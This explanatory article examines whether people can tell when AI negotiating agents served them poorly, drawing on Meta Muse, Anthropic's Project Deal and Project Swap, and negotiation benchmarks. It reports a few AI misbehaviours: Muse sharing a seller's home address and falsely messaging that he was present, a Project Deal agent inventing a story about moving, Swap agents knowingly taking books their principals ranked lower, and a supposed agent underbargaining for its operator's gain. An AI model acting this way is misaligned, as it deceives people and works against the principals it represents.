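# Whether people can judge the fairness of outcomes produced by AI agents they did not supervise

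## Delegating to an AI agent and seeing only the result

An AI agent is software that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out on its own, by searching the web, writing messages, filling in forms and making payments. The person it acts for is the principal. Both terms come from economics, where, for example, a homeowner is the principal and her estate agent is the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply them in *The Coasean Singularity* to software that searches, negotiates and trades for people.

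Someone who sends a person or a program to bargain for them usually learns the price and not much else. They then have to judge how well the agent did from little more than that result. It is not obvious that people can do this, or that they would notice if a different agent would have got them a better deal.

Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why people delegate such work to agents. An agent may decide better than they would, because it can go through more information than a person has time for. Or it may decide no better, possibly worse, but save them a great deal of effort. The second reason makes it harder to say whether someone who gets a worse result has lost out. A seller who gives up $10 to avoid an evening of haggling may be right to think it worth the money. But if two agents would both save her the evening and one would get her $15 more, the saved effort does not explain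 the difference.

The same authors describe a good agent as one that is capable, knows what the principal prefers, and acts faithfully on it. A principal who sees only a low price cannot tell whether the agent bargained poorly, misread an instruction or favoured somebody else's interest. This makes agents similar to what economists call credence goods, services whose quality the customer cannot fully judge even after receiving them.

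### Agents that already buy and sell

Consumers can now delegate to AI agents in this way. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it reads email, books travel, negotiates, and pays with the user's card. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI released a rival, Dots, later in September to subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened Dots to those paying $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). These reports don't show how many people let an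 agent bargain for them, since someone can set up an account without having the agent negotiate anything.

Forlini also reported that in November OpenAI began to route different Dots tasks to different underlying models, some of which use less computing power than its top model. Models that use less computing power are not necessarily worse, and OpenAI reports better results on demanding tasks from its newer models. Still, two errands for the same person, on the same subscription, may now run on models of different strength, which could affect the quality of the results.

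*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes an early sale that went wrong. In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put Muse in charge of selling his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there. He learned of it afterwards from Muse, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026).

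The address understandably alarmed people. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quoted a second complaint from Robb, that the agent had agreed to a "lowball price". He could call the price low because he had his own idea of what the keyboard was worth. But a seller in Robb's position can't see whether the buyer would have paid more, or whether another agent would have persuaded him to.

### One sale from instructions to result

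A hypothetical sale helps show what is missing. Ruth wants to sell a film camera she no longer uses. She tells her agent to ask for $120 and accept nothing under $70, then goes to work.

That afternoon, a first buyer offers $85. The agent rejects the offer and asks for $110, and the buyer does not reply. A second buyer, who would pay up to $110, offers $60 and says the light meter may need repair. After a few messages, the agent agrees to $80. In the evening, Ruth reads that her camera sold for $80 and that the buyer will collect it on Saturday.

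| Step | What Ruth knows | What stays hidden from her |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her asking price ($120) and her minimum ($70) | What buyers will pay, and how well this agent bargains |
| First buyer | Nothing yet | An offer of $85, which the agent turned down |
| Second buyer | Nothing yet | The opening offer of $60, the remark about the light meter, the buyer's limit of $110 |
| Agreement | Nothing yet | That the agent stopped with $30 of room left |
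| Result | The price ($80) and the day of collection | All of the above, and what another agent would have got |

Some of the hidden facts are easier to recover than others. Ruth might find the $85 offer if she looked, because an agent can keep a record; Constantin notes that every action Muse takes leaves an audit trail. She would still have to decide what to make of it, since refusing $85 was a reasonable gamble with an asking price of $120, and good agents lose such gambles too. The second buyer's limit is harder to recover because only he knows it, and a sensible buyer wouldn't reveal it. No record can show what another agent would have got, because that sale never took place.

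A few terms help to describe this sale. A **reservation price** is the lowest price a seller would accept, or the highest a buyer would pay. Ruth's is $70 and the second buyer's is $110, so any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. **Surplus** is the gap between a party's reservation price and the price agreed, which is what the deal is worth to that party:

- Ruth's surplus: $80 − $70 = $10
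- The buyer's surplus: $110 − $80 = $30

The two shares add up to $40 at any price, because their sum is the difference between the two reservation prices. Every dollar that a better agent wins for Ruth therefore comes out of the buyer's share.

The **counterfactual outcome** is what the principal would have got from another agent in the same situation. Suppose a second agent, with the same instructions and the same two buyers, would have negotiated for a few more messages and closed at $95. Ruth's surplus would have been $25, so her choice of agent cost her $15. A difference like this is an **agent quality gap** if it comes from how capable the agents are. A tougher agent is not always better, though. One that insisted on $115 would have lost both buyers, and Ruth would still have the camera and a surplus of zero.

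The example simplifies real life by giving Ruth a definite minimum, which she has told the agent. Shahidi and colleagues point out that principals often cannot state their preferences fully, and that agents can misread the preferences they do state. A home seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else. A buyer who used an agent therefore has a harder time than a seller working out even her own surplus.

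### How closely the principal supervises

Ruth's sale is an example of **unsupervised delegation**, in which the principal gives instructions beforehand, does not watch or approve the steps, and sees only the result. Under supervised delegation, she would have read the messages as they arrived and could have intervened. She would have seen the $85 offer and might have taken it. A middle arrangement is approval at the end, where the agent bargains alone but the deal does not bind the principal until she consents.

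Approving a deal at the end protects a principal less than it appears to. If Ruth got a message proposing $80, she would very likely agree because her minimum is $70. Her veto protects her from a price below that minimum, and a veto would have let Robb prevent a stranger from coming to his door. But it doesn't help her tell whether $80 is a poor price for that camera and that buyer. If she refuses, she loses a certain $10 of surplus without knowing whether a better deal was available.

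Consumer agents mix these arrangements. Constantin describes Sentinel, a security component in Muse, as letting low-risk tasks through and stopping to ask before anything consequential. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse asks before sending an email or spending money. A check on spending would not by itself catch an agent that sells something for too little, because a sale brings money in.

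Meta executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore lets users authorise lower-risk tasks in advance, with permissions that can cover a single transaction, a service or a period of time. Nobody then supervises some work that the user would otherwise have approved, and people can be unsure how much they have handed over. When Sood wrote about Robb's case, it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on one he had already given. Meta's David Singleton said that in similar reports the company had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly, but he did not say what had happened in Robb's case.

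### Three questions about one price

When Ruth sees her $80, she might ask whether she did well, whether the deal was fair to both sides, or whether her agent served her as well as another would have. People use "good deal" to cover all three questions, but the answers depend on different facts and can differ.

Ruth can tell that she gained, because she would have taken $70 and she got $80. To judge whether the deal was fair to both sides, she needs a standard of fairness and, for some standards, information she lacks. If a fair deal splits the surplus evenly, the fair price was $90, and the buyer got three quarters of the gain. Ruth cannot calculate that without knowing the most he would have paid. Other people would judge by the going rate for such cameras, or by whether anyone lied. To know how well her agent served her, she would need to know that the other agent would have got $95.

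Suppose instead that the second buyer's limit is $82, not $110, and that there is no first buyer. Ruth reads the same message in the evening and has the same surplus of $10, so she cannot tell this version from the first. This buyer gains only $2, so the split heavily favours Ruth, and no agent could have got more than another $2 out of him. The agent looked slack in the first version, but in this one it did nearly as well as possible.

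A deal can also be fair even when the agent has served its principal poorly. Had Ruth's agent closed at $90 with the original buyer, the two sides would have shared the surplus equally, and a fully informed principal could call the deal perfectly fair. Ruth would still have received $5 less than the other agent would have got her. Someone who rates such a deal as fair may therefore have correctly judged how it treated the two parties, without having been asked to compare the two agents.

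In surveys of principals, **perceived fairness** is a person's rating of how fair a deal was, and **satisfaction** is a rating of how pleased they are with a deal or a set of deals. Either may or may not vary with the quality of the agent. **Detection** is stricter because it requires judgements that differ reliably according to whether the agent served the principal better or worse. To test for it, a researcher has to know or at least estimate the counterfactual outcome, which means running the same sales again with different agents. Ordinary markets do not allow such reruns, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) included them in an office marketplace where agents of unequal strength traded employees' belongings without any sign-off from their principals.

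## Project Deal: unequal agents and equal fairness ratings

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the Project Deal marketplace for one week in December 2025 at its San Francisco office. It recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. They offered things they no longer wanted, including a lab-grown ruby, a broken folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and Claude agents did all the buying and selling. Afterwards the participants met to hand over the goods. Each received the $100 as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned and spent.

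Most earlier economics research on bargaining between AI agents used invented items, which have no owners who could say whether they are happy with the sale price. Anthropic counts the use of real belongings among the study's main contributions.

The participants were not typical customers, because they had volunteered, worked for the company whose agents represented them, and were trading with colleagues. One participant, Mark, told Claude that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Someone with that attitude may forgive a low price that would annoy a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Anthropic calls the study a pilot with a self-selected pool of participants.

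### From a short interview to a finished deal

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. A seller's agent therefore began with roughly what Ruth gave hers, an asking price and a minimum.

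The agents traded on Slack. The system went through them in random order, and each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. They had no set bargaining procedure, so they looked for matches and haggled in ordinary language. They did not consult their principals during the bargaining or get their approval for the final deals. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

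The sale of the folding bike shows what the bargaining was like. A participant called Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent posted a mournful appeal for any kind of bike. Celine's agent offered the folding bike, which was about ten years old and needed repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

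The ten-minute interviews left a lot out. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. The snowboard's buyer could see at once that something had gone wrong, but a seller whose agent settles for $10 too little gets no such signal.

### Four runs with the same people and goods

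Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same participants, belongings and interviews. The runs differed in which model acted for each person, either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

| Run | Model acting for each participant | Visible to participants on Slack | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
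| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

In runs B and C, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Haiku. Many therefore had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, which gave Anthropic something close to the rerun that Ruth's sale lacked.

The rerun was not exact, because other people's agents and the order in which agents took turns also changed between B and C. If Haiku sold somebody's lamp for $5 less, the cause might be the weaker model, or a keen buyer might already have spent their budget on something else. Differences between the models only show up reliably when averaged over many people and items.

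Participants could read the bargaining in runs A and B but could not intervene, so the experiment is a slightly less strict example of unsupervised delegation than Ruth's sale, in which she saw nothing until the evening. But participants did not know how the runs differed or which one would count.

Only the deals from run A were carried out, and Opus represented everyone in that run, so nobody lost money from being represented by Haiku. In the Haiku deals, two agents reached an agreement that nobody carried out. Participants learned this only after they had answered the survey, so when they judged a Haiku deal, they could not rule out that it was the real one.

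### More deals and better prices for Opus users

In run A the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Every deal has a buyer and a seller, so the average participant took part in between five and six deals.

In the mixed runs, participants completed an estimated 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a thousand such experiments. Anthropic calculated the estimate by comparing each participant's number of deals across the two mixed runs. Someone with many desirable things to sell has them in both runs, so that advantage cancels out. Participants who drew the same model twice add nothing to the estimate.

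Two extra deals is a lot when the average is between five and six. But people may not all gain that much if everyone switched to Opus, because the agents were competing for the same goods and limited budgets. Some of the deals that Opus agents closed could have been deals that Haiku agents missed.

The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was 6.63 percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent was offering it, but this result (p = 0.057) narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Participants listed about eight items each, so the difference comes to roughly half an extra sale per person. Most of the two extra deals were therefore probably purchases, and whether those were a benefit depends on how much participants wanted their colleagues' belongings.

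Opus sellers also got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once by an Opus agent and once by a Haiku agent. On average, Opus got $3.64 more for the same item (p = 0.011). Anthropic illustrates the difference with two items whose price gaps were more than seven times that average. An Opus agent sold Celine's bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent listed a ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

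The 44 pairs leave out every item that sold in only one of the two runs, so if Haiku failed to sell something that Opus sold for $20, the price comparison excludes that failure. The comparison also does not account for who was buying, and an Opus seller might have had an easier time in one run because the buyer's agent was Haiku.

Anthropic dealt with the second problem by estimating the effects of the seller's and the buyer's model together, using all 782 deals from the four runs. The method was a regression, a calculation that separates the contributions of several factors to a result. It gave each item its own baseline price, so that a ruby was only ever compared with the same ruby. For the same item:

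- an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030)
- an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015)

The estimates come from the 161 items that sold at least twice. Runs A and D had no Haiku agents, so they provided no direct comparison between the models, but they helped establish each item's usual price. The median price across all runs was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is about an eighth of the mean price.

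The two effects nearly cancel. If both sides move from Haiku to Opus, the seller's new agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. On these estimates, participants gained on price from having a better agent than the other party, but gained almost nothing if both had a good one. Someone could therefore get worse prices while keeping the same agent, because other people had upgraded theirs.

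Anthropic cautions that these price estimates may overstate how much the model changed the price of a given deal. People were randomly assigned a model, but the agents' deals were not random, and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers. Ruth might not care whether her agent argued well or found a keener buyer, since she gets the money either way, but these are different skills and the experiment does not fully separate them.

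### Why the average prices tell a different story

The simplest way to look for an advantage is to average the prices for each pairing of models in the mixed runs. This gives a rather confusing picture:

| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus seller** | $18.63 (115 deals) | $24.18 (93 deals) |
| **Haiku seller** | $18.84 (104 deals) | $19.69 (52 deals) |

The top row appears to show that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $5.55 more than Opus buyers did, over twice the $2.45 that the regression attributes to the buyer's model. The left-hand column appears to show that Opus sellers got 21 cents less from Opus buyers than Haiku sellers did.

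However, the four averages cover different goods, because the agents chose what to trade and with whom. Prices ranged from a few dollars for ping-pong balls to $65 for the ruby, so a handful of expensive items can noticeably shift an average over 52 or 93 deals.

Suppose Haiku sells only the bike, for $38. Opus sells the bike for $65 and also sells a $5 mug that Haiku could not sell. Opus brings in $32 more than Haiku, but its average price is lower, at $35 rather than $38. The same-item estimates avoid this problem because they compare what each agent got for the bike.

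The same-item figures are the ones to use for estimating how much a weaker agent costs its principal. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* follows them with the $24.18 and $18.63 averages, as Anthropic's own account does, and a reader could easily mistake the $5.55 difference for the extra amount a buyer pays when represented by Haiku.

### How participants judged the results

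After trading ended, Anthropic surveyed the participants, showing them what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs. They still did not know which run was real or which model had acted for them in each. Sixty-one of the 69 started the survey and all 61 reached the question asking them to rank the runs, but only 52 finished. About a quarter of the participants therefore gave incomplete answers or none. If those who did not finish were less pleased with their agents than the rest, the ratings are too favourable, but the published results do not show whether they were.

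Participants could compare four sets of results for the same belongings, whereas a real customer like Ruth has only one price for her camera.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a two-sided scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair and 1 and 7 were equally unfair, but to opposite parties. Anthropic describes the ends only as "unfair to one party" and "unfair to the other", so it doesn't specify whether a 6 means that the participant did too well or too badly.

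The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The same results also circulate as 4.053 for Opus and 4.045 for Haiku, which reverses the order. Either gap is too small to matter in practice, at about a hundredth of a point on a scale that spans six points.

Participants rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.217 points higher, again on a scale from 1 to 7, when Opus had acted for them. The p-value was 0.378, so a gap this large would be quite common even if the model had no effect on satisfaction. Anthropic compared each person's ratings under the two models so that generally cheerful participants would not distort the result.

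Participants also ranked the four runs from best to worst, considering everything their agent had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in three (p = 0.345).

The ranking covers more than price. An agent that got a poor price for the lamp but found a book its principal had wanted for years could deserve first place. So the 11 people who preferred their Haiku run were not necessarily mistaken.

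Anthropic concluded that Haiku users got worse deals and "didn't seem to notice it". It warned that people with weaker agents in a real market might not realise they were worse off, but added that it had not designed the experiment to examine this closely. The Decoder reported that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out", which goes beyond the published results. Participants said how fair the deals were, how satisfied they felt and which run they liked best, but the published results don't include a question asking them to identify the weaker agent.

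Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. But everyone had Opus in at least two of the four runs, so these answers can't show how people would feel about a service that gave them only Haiku.

### Telling the agent to bargain harder

Someone who suspects their agent is weak might try to compensate with tougher instructions. About 41% of participants had asked for aggressive bargaining in their interviews. One of them, Brian, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts to identify these participants, then compared their results with everyone else's.

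Their items were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The items that did sell went for roughly $6 more, but tough talk may not be the reason, because these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Perhaps they owned better things or valued them more highly.

To separate the effect of bargaining from that of the asking price, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a seller's minimum and asking price the agent secured. Ruth asked $120, would accept $70 and got $80, so her agent secured $10 of a possible $50. If she had been selling a better camera with an asking price of $170 and a minimum of $120, a sale at $130 would have brought in far more money for the same share. On this measure, the advantage of aggressive sellers shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.275).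 Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that was also not statistically significant (p = 0.778).

The agents had not ignored their instructions. Rowan's, for example, stayed in character as a cowboy even when selling a toy dog. Anthropic concluded that model quality mattered much more than the instructions. It noted some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

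The experiment measured the effect of the model much better than the effect of the instructions. The models were assigned at random, and many participants had both. Participants chose their own instructions and kept them in all four runs, so testing aggression meant comparing different people, who had different belongings and valued them differently. Aggressive instructions added an estimated 5.2 points to the likelihood of a sale and Opus added 6.63, but the first estimate is far less certain. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit from tougher instructions.

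In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, though the instructions may have had some effect. Agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would go home with a book.

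The sequel also measured success differently. Participants ranked ten books by how much they wanted to read them, and Anthropic used the rankings to score how well each agent had represented its principal. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents did not know about their principals, and much less to how the agents traded. An agent can get a good price for a book that its principal does not particularly want, and comparing prices would not reveal the mistake.

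## What it means for an agent to have done worse

Anthropic judged its agents mainly by prices and completed deals in Project Deal, and by how much people wanted the books they ended up with in Project Swap. An agent can do well by one of these measures and badly by another, so it helps to define "worse" before asking whether people notice a worse agent.

Judging whether an agent did worse means comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. A principal's **loss** is the counterfactual outcome minus the actual one. Ruth's agent sold her camera for $80 and another agent would have got $95, so her loss was $15. If her agent had got the higher price, her loss would have been negative, which is a gain.

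How much Ruth gained or lost depends on which alternative her agent is compared with. It got her $10 more than the stubborn agent that insisted on $115 and lost both buyers, but $30 less than an ideal agent that knew the buyer's limit of $110 would have. The second comparison shows how much money was available, but it is a harsh way to judge an agent, since no real one could have known that limit exactly.

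Ruth could also have sold the camera herself, and she might have done worse. *PieArena* (2026) had people negotiate against AI models in business cases. On average, they got 39.7% of the surplus in a case about a sale and 53.8% in a case about hiring, where the difference from half could be chance.

### The folding bike in dollars and in shares

Fifteen dollars is a lot to lose on a camera and nothing on a house. To compare deals of different sizes, researchers often work out what share of the available surplus each side captured. For a seller:

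share = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

A seller's share is 0% if she gets only her minimum and 100% if she gets the most the buyer would pay. Ruth's share was ($80 − $70) ÷ ($110 − $70), or 25%. The better agent would have got her 62.5%.

The folding bike from Project Deal makes a good test, because the same seller sold it to the same buyer at two very different prices. Rowan's agent had advertised that he would spend up to $100 on a bike. Suppose Celine would have accepted $30.

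| | Opus sells the bike | Haiku sells the bike |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $65 | $38 |
| Celine's surplus | $35 | $8 |
| Rowan's surplus | $35 | $62 |
| Celine's share | 50% | 11% |

Haiku's price was 42% lower, which cut Celine's surplus by 77%. The first $30 of either price only compensates her for giving up the bike, so the whole difference in price comes out of her surplus.

The dollar loss is $27 whatever Celine's minimum was, but the shares depend on that minimum. They would be 65% and 38% if she had been willing to give the bike away, and 44% and 2% if she had wanted at least $37. Rowan's maximum is also uncertain. His agent offered up to $100 for "the right ride", but he may have valued a ten-year-old folding bike with a bad latch at less than that.

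When Anthropic tested aggressive instructions, it measured bargaining success using the seller's asking price in place of the buyer's maximum in this formula. Anthropic knew the asking prices from its interviews, whereas a buyer's true limit for a particular item is hard to establish. However, a higher asking price makes an agent look worse for the same sale. Ruth's agent scores 20% on that measure, but would have scored 50% if she had asked for $90 and still sold at $80.

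### Deals that fall through and deals that waste value

If Celine's agent had not sold the bike, she would have lost $35 compared with the Opus sale. That is only $8 more than she lost when Haiku sold it cheaply.

An agent that holds out for high prices may lose a lot of sales. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Each seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and each buyer's agent had a budget. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest average margin on the sales it made, but it closed relatively few. GPT-3.5 closed many sales at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. A seller who looked only at margins would have picked GPT-4o-mini, and one who only counted sales might have been happy with GPT-3.5.

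A completed deal can also waste value. The buyer and seller of a used camera have little to settle except the price, but business contracts have more terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied agents that had to agree on both a quantity of goods and a total payment, when only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If the order is too small, the two sides miss sales that would have covered their costs, and if it is too large, they produce goods that nobody buys.

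When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba captured 98.9% of the surplus that a perfect contract would have created, while older models from the same companies captured 91.0%. The older models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the most capable models never accepted one.

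Celine's $27 went to Rowan, but when a good deal falls through or the parties order the wrong quantity, neither party gets the lost value. A weak agent may therefore leave both principals worse off, including the one who thought they had the advantage.

### The result depends on the other agent

Celine's loss on price was Rowan's gain, so anyone who claims that an agent gets worse prices has to say who was on the other side and whether the agent was buying or selling.

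Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Switching buyer models changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while switching seller models changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Someone who uses the same weak agent to buy and sell could therefore lose far more on the sales.

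More capable models do not always win the larger share. Liang and Xu had the top models from three companies negotiate with one another as both buyers and sellers. Google's Gemini-3-Pro captured 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was very good at finding contracts that created value, but it captured only 27% of the surplus as a seller.

Among OpenAI's models, the pattern was closer to what Anthropic found. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Project Deal compared two Claude models, so it can't show whether switching to another company's more capable model would get a customer better prices. Liang and Xu did not test any Claude models.

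### When a better price is not a better result

Economists use "welfare" to mean how well off a person is. An agent can easily lower its principal's welfare while getting an excellent price on every trade, if it trades things the principal did not want to trade.

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a second copy of his own snowboard, an obvious case of an agent doing badly. Opus, the stronger model, made the purchase, since it represented everyone in the run where goods actually changed hands. The purchase still counted as a completed deal, and it could have counted as a success in a comparison of prices.

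Such a purchase can outweigh better bargaining. In a made-up example, a man owns a lamp that he would sell for $10 or more. One agent sells it for $20, then spends $50 on a snowboard worth $10 to him. Another sells the lamp for $15 and buys nothing.

- First agent: $10 gained on the lamp, $40 lost on the snowboard, so he is $30 worse off
- Second agent: $5 gained on the lamp, so he is $5 better off

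The first agent got a better price for the lamp and closed one more deal, but the person both agents represented should prefer the second by $35. If he ranked the second agent's results higher, a researcher who looked only at the lamp would wrongly conclude that he had failed to notice his loss.

Some of what people got from Project Deal, such as the free day with a colleague's dog, had no meaningful price. Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for the ping-pong balls. By ordinary accounting she got nothing for the money, but she had asked for that. Mark, who did not want to seem like a haggler, also told Claude that he saw the market as a chance to help colleagues take up hobbies. If his agent sold a colleague art supplies cheaply, he may not have considered the low price a loss.

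This is a strong objection to measuring success by the number of deals, but a weaker one to comparing prices for the same item. Celine gave up the same bike in both sales, so unless she enjoyed giving Rowan a bargain, she would have been better off with $65 than with $38.

But how much a participant wants an item can easily outweigh the usual price difference. Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent's advantage was roughly $2.50 a deal. The average participant made between five and six deals in run A, so the advantage comes to about $14 per person. Even a participant who lost money on several deals in the Haiku run could care more about getting one book he really wanted, or ending up with a snowboard he didn't want.

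### Experiments that fix what a deal is worth

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what each outcome is worth to each side. The exercise is less realistic because no one actually receives the goods, but the researchers know exactly how much an agent won or lost.

Zhu and colleagues used this method to estimate the cost of a weak agent. They had DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators, act for both buyer and seller, then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two smaller Qwen models. They compared the prices paid in the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. With a weak agent selling, the price fell by 9.5% on average and by 14.13% with GPT-3.5, the worst case. With a weak agent buying, the price rose by 1% to 2%.

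The authors describe the sellers' figures as lost profit, but they calculated them from the prices paid, without subtracting what the goods cost the seller. The loss of profit can be much larger. For example, their data include a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discount when both agents were strong, 6.11%, the seller would make about $3,750, compared with about $715 at the 17.35% discount that GPT-3.5 conceded on average. A 12% lower price would therefore reduce the seller's profit by about four fifths.

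These estimates have limits. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate the results. The 39 negotiations also exclude every case where a weak agent failed to close a deal. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 was several generations behind the best models when the study appeared, and few people would choose it as an agent now.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested newer models in two tasks, buying a product and arranging a meeting. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, always acted for the other side. Microsoft scored each result for **outcome optimality**, which is the share formula from the principal's side. For a buyer, that is:

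outcome optimality = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

A score of 1 means the buyer paid the least the seller would accept, and 0 means she paid the most she was willing to. Using the assumed figures for the folding bike, Rowan's agent would have scored 0.5 against Opus and 0.89 against Haiku.

For meetings, the benchmark gave every free slot a value between 0 and 1 based on how much the user liked it. The slots the user liked best were the ones the other person liked least, so an agent that agreed too readily would get the user a low-value slot.

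In the purchases, every model scored at or near zero. The agents nearly always completed the deal but gave the seller almost all of the surplus. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best possible result helped somewhat. GPT-5.4's score rose the most, by 0.12, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

In these cases, a person who had set a limit of $100 would see a completed purchase at about $100. Nothing has obviously gone wrong, since the agent got the product and stayed within the budget. The other tested agents would not have done much better, so if loss is defined as a comparison between agents, she has lost very little by choosing this one, although it bargained badly. Even Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing when it bought from another copy of itself, so a gap between the two models cannot explain the result.

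The rules of the test may partly explain this. The seller moved first and always opened above the buyer's limit, so the buyer's agent had to talk the price down before a deal was possible. Zhu and colleagues noticed that buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept as soon as the price dropped below the budget. If the agents in Microsoft's test did the same, they would have stopped bargaining just as their principals began to gain.

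### Bad luck and bad bargaining

One poor result does not prove that an agent is bad, and an agent that accepts any offer will sometimes do well because it meets a generous buyer. Microsoft therefore gave each agent a second score, for **due diligence**.

To calculate the score, the researchers wrote a fixed set of rules for what a competent representative would do at each point: gather the relevant information, open with a position that favours the principal, and concede only after trying better options. They then counted how often the agent's decisions matched the rules. An agent that followed the rules in eight of ten decisions would score 0.8.

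Microsoft divided both scores at 0.5 and sorted the results into four groups:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or above** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

In the purchases, GPT-4.1 was negligent 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective about 90% of the time, meaning they made most of the right moves but still got a poor price. The models did better at scheduling, where all four were robust in more than half of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%.

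The rules for scoring due diligence reflect somebody's view of good bargaining and may not suit every principal. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing hard for a preferred time can be a mistake when the other person is a senior executive. The high diligence scores in the purchases also suggest that the rules leave out some of what a buyer needs in order to do well.

Microsoft reports a simpler sign of carelessness from an earlier simulated marketplace, where agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time without looking at alternatives. Not every model or situation reached that rate. In Ruth's case, such an agent would have accepted the first buyer's $85, which by luck was more than the $80 she got.

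### Weak agents, poor instructions and divided loyalties

At least three causes could explain Ruth's $80, and each has a different remedy. Her agent may have been a weak negotiator that gave in when the buyer mentioned the light meter. Ruth may have told it to sell the camera that day, in which case a strong agent might also have taken $80. Or the agent may have been able to get $95 but not tried, perhaps because the company that runs it earns more from quick sales.

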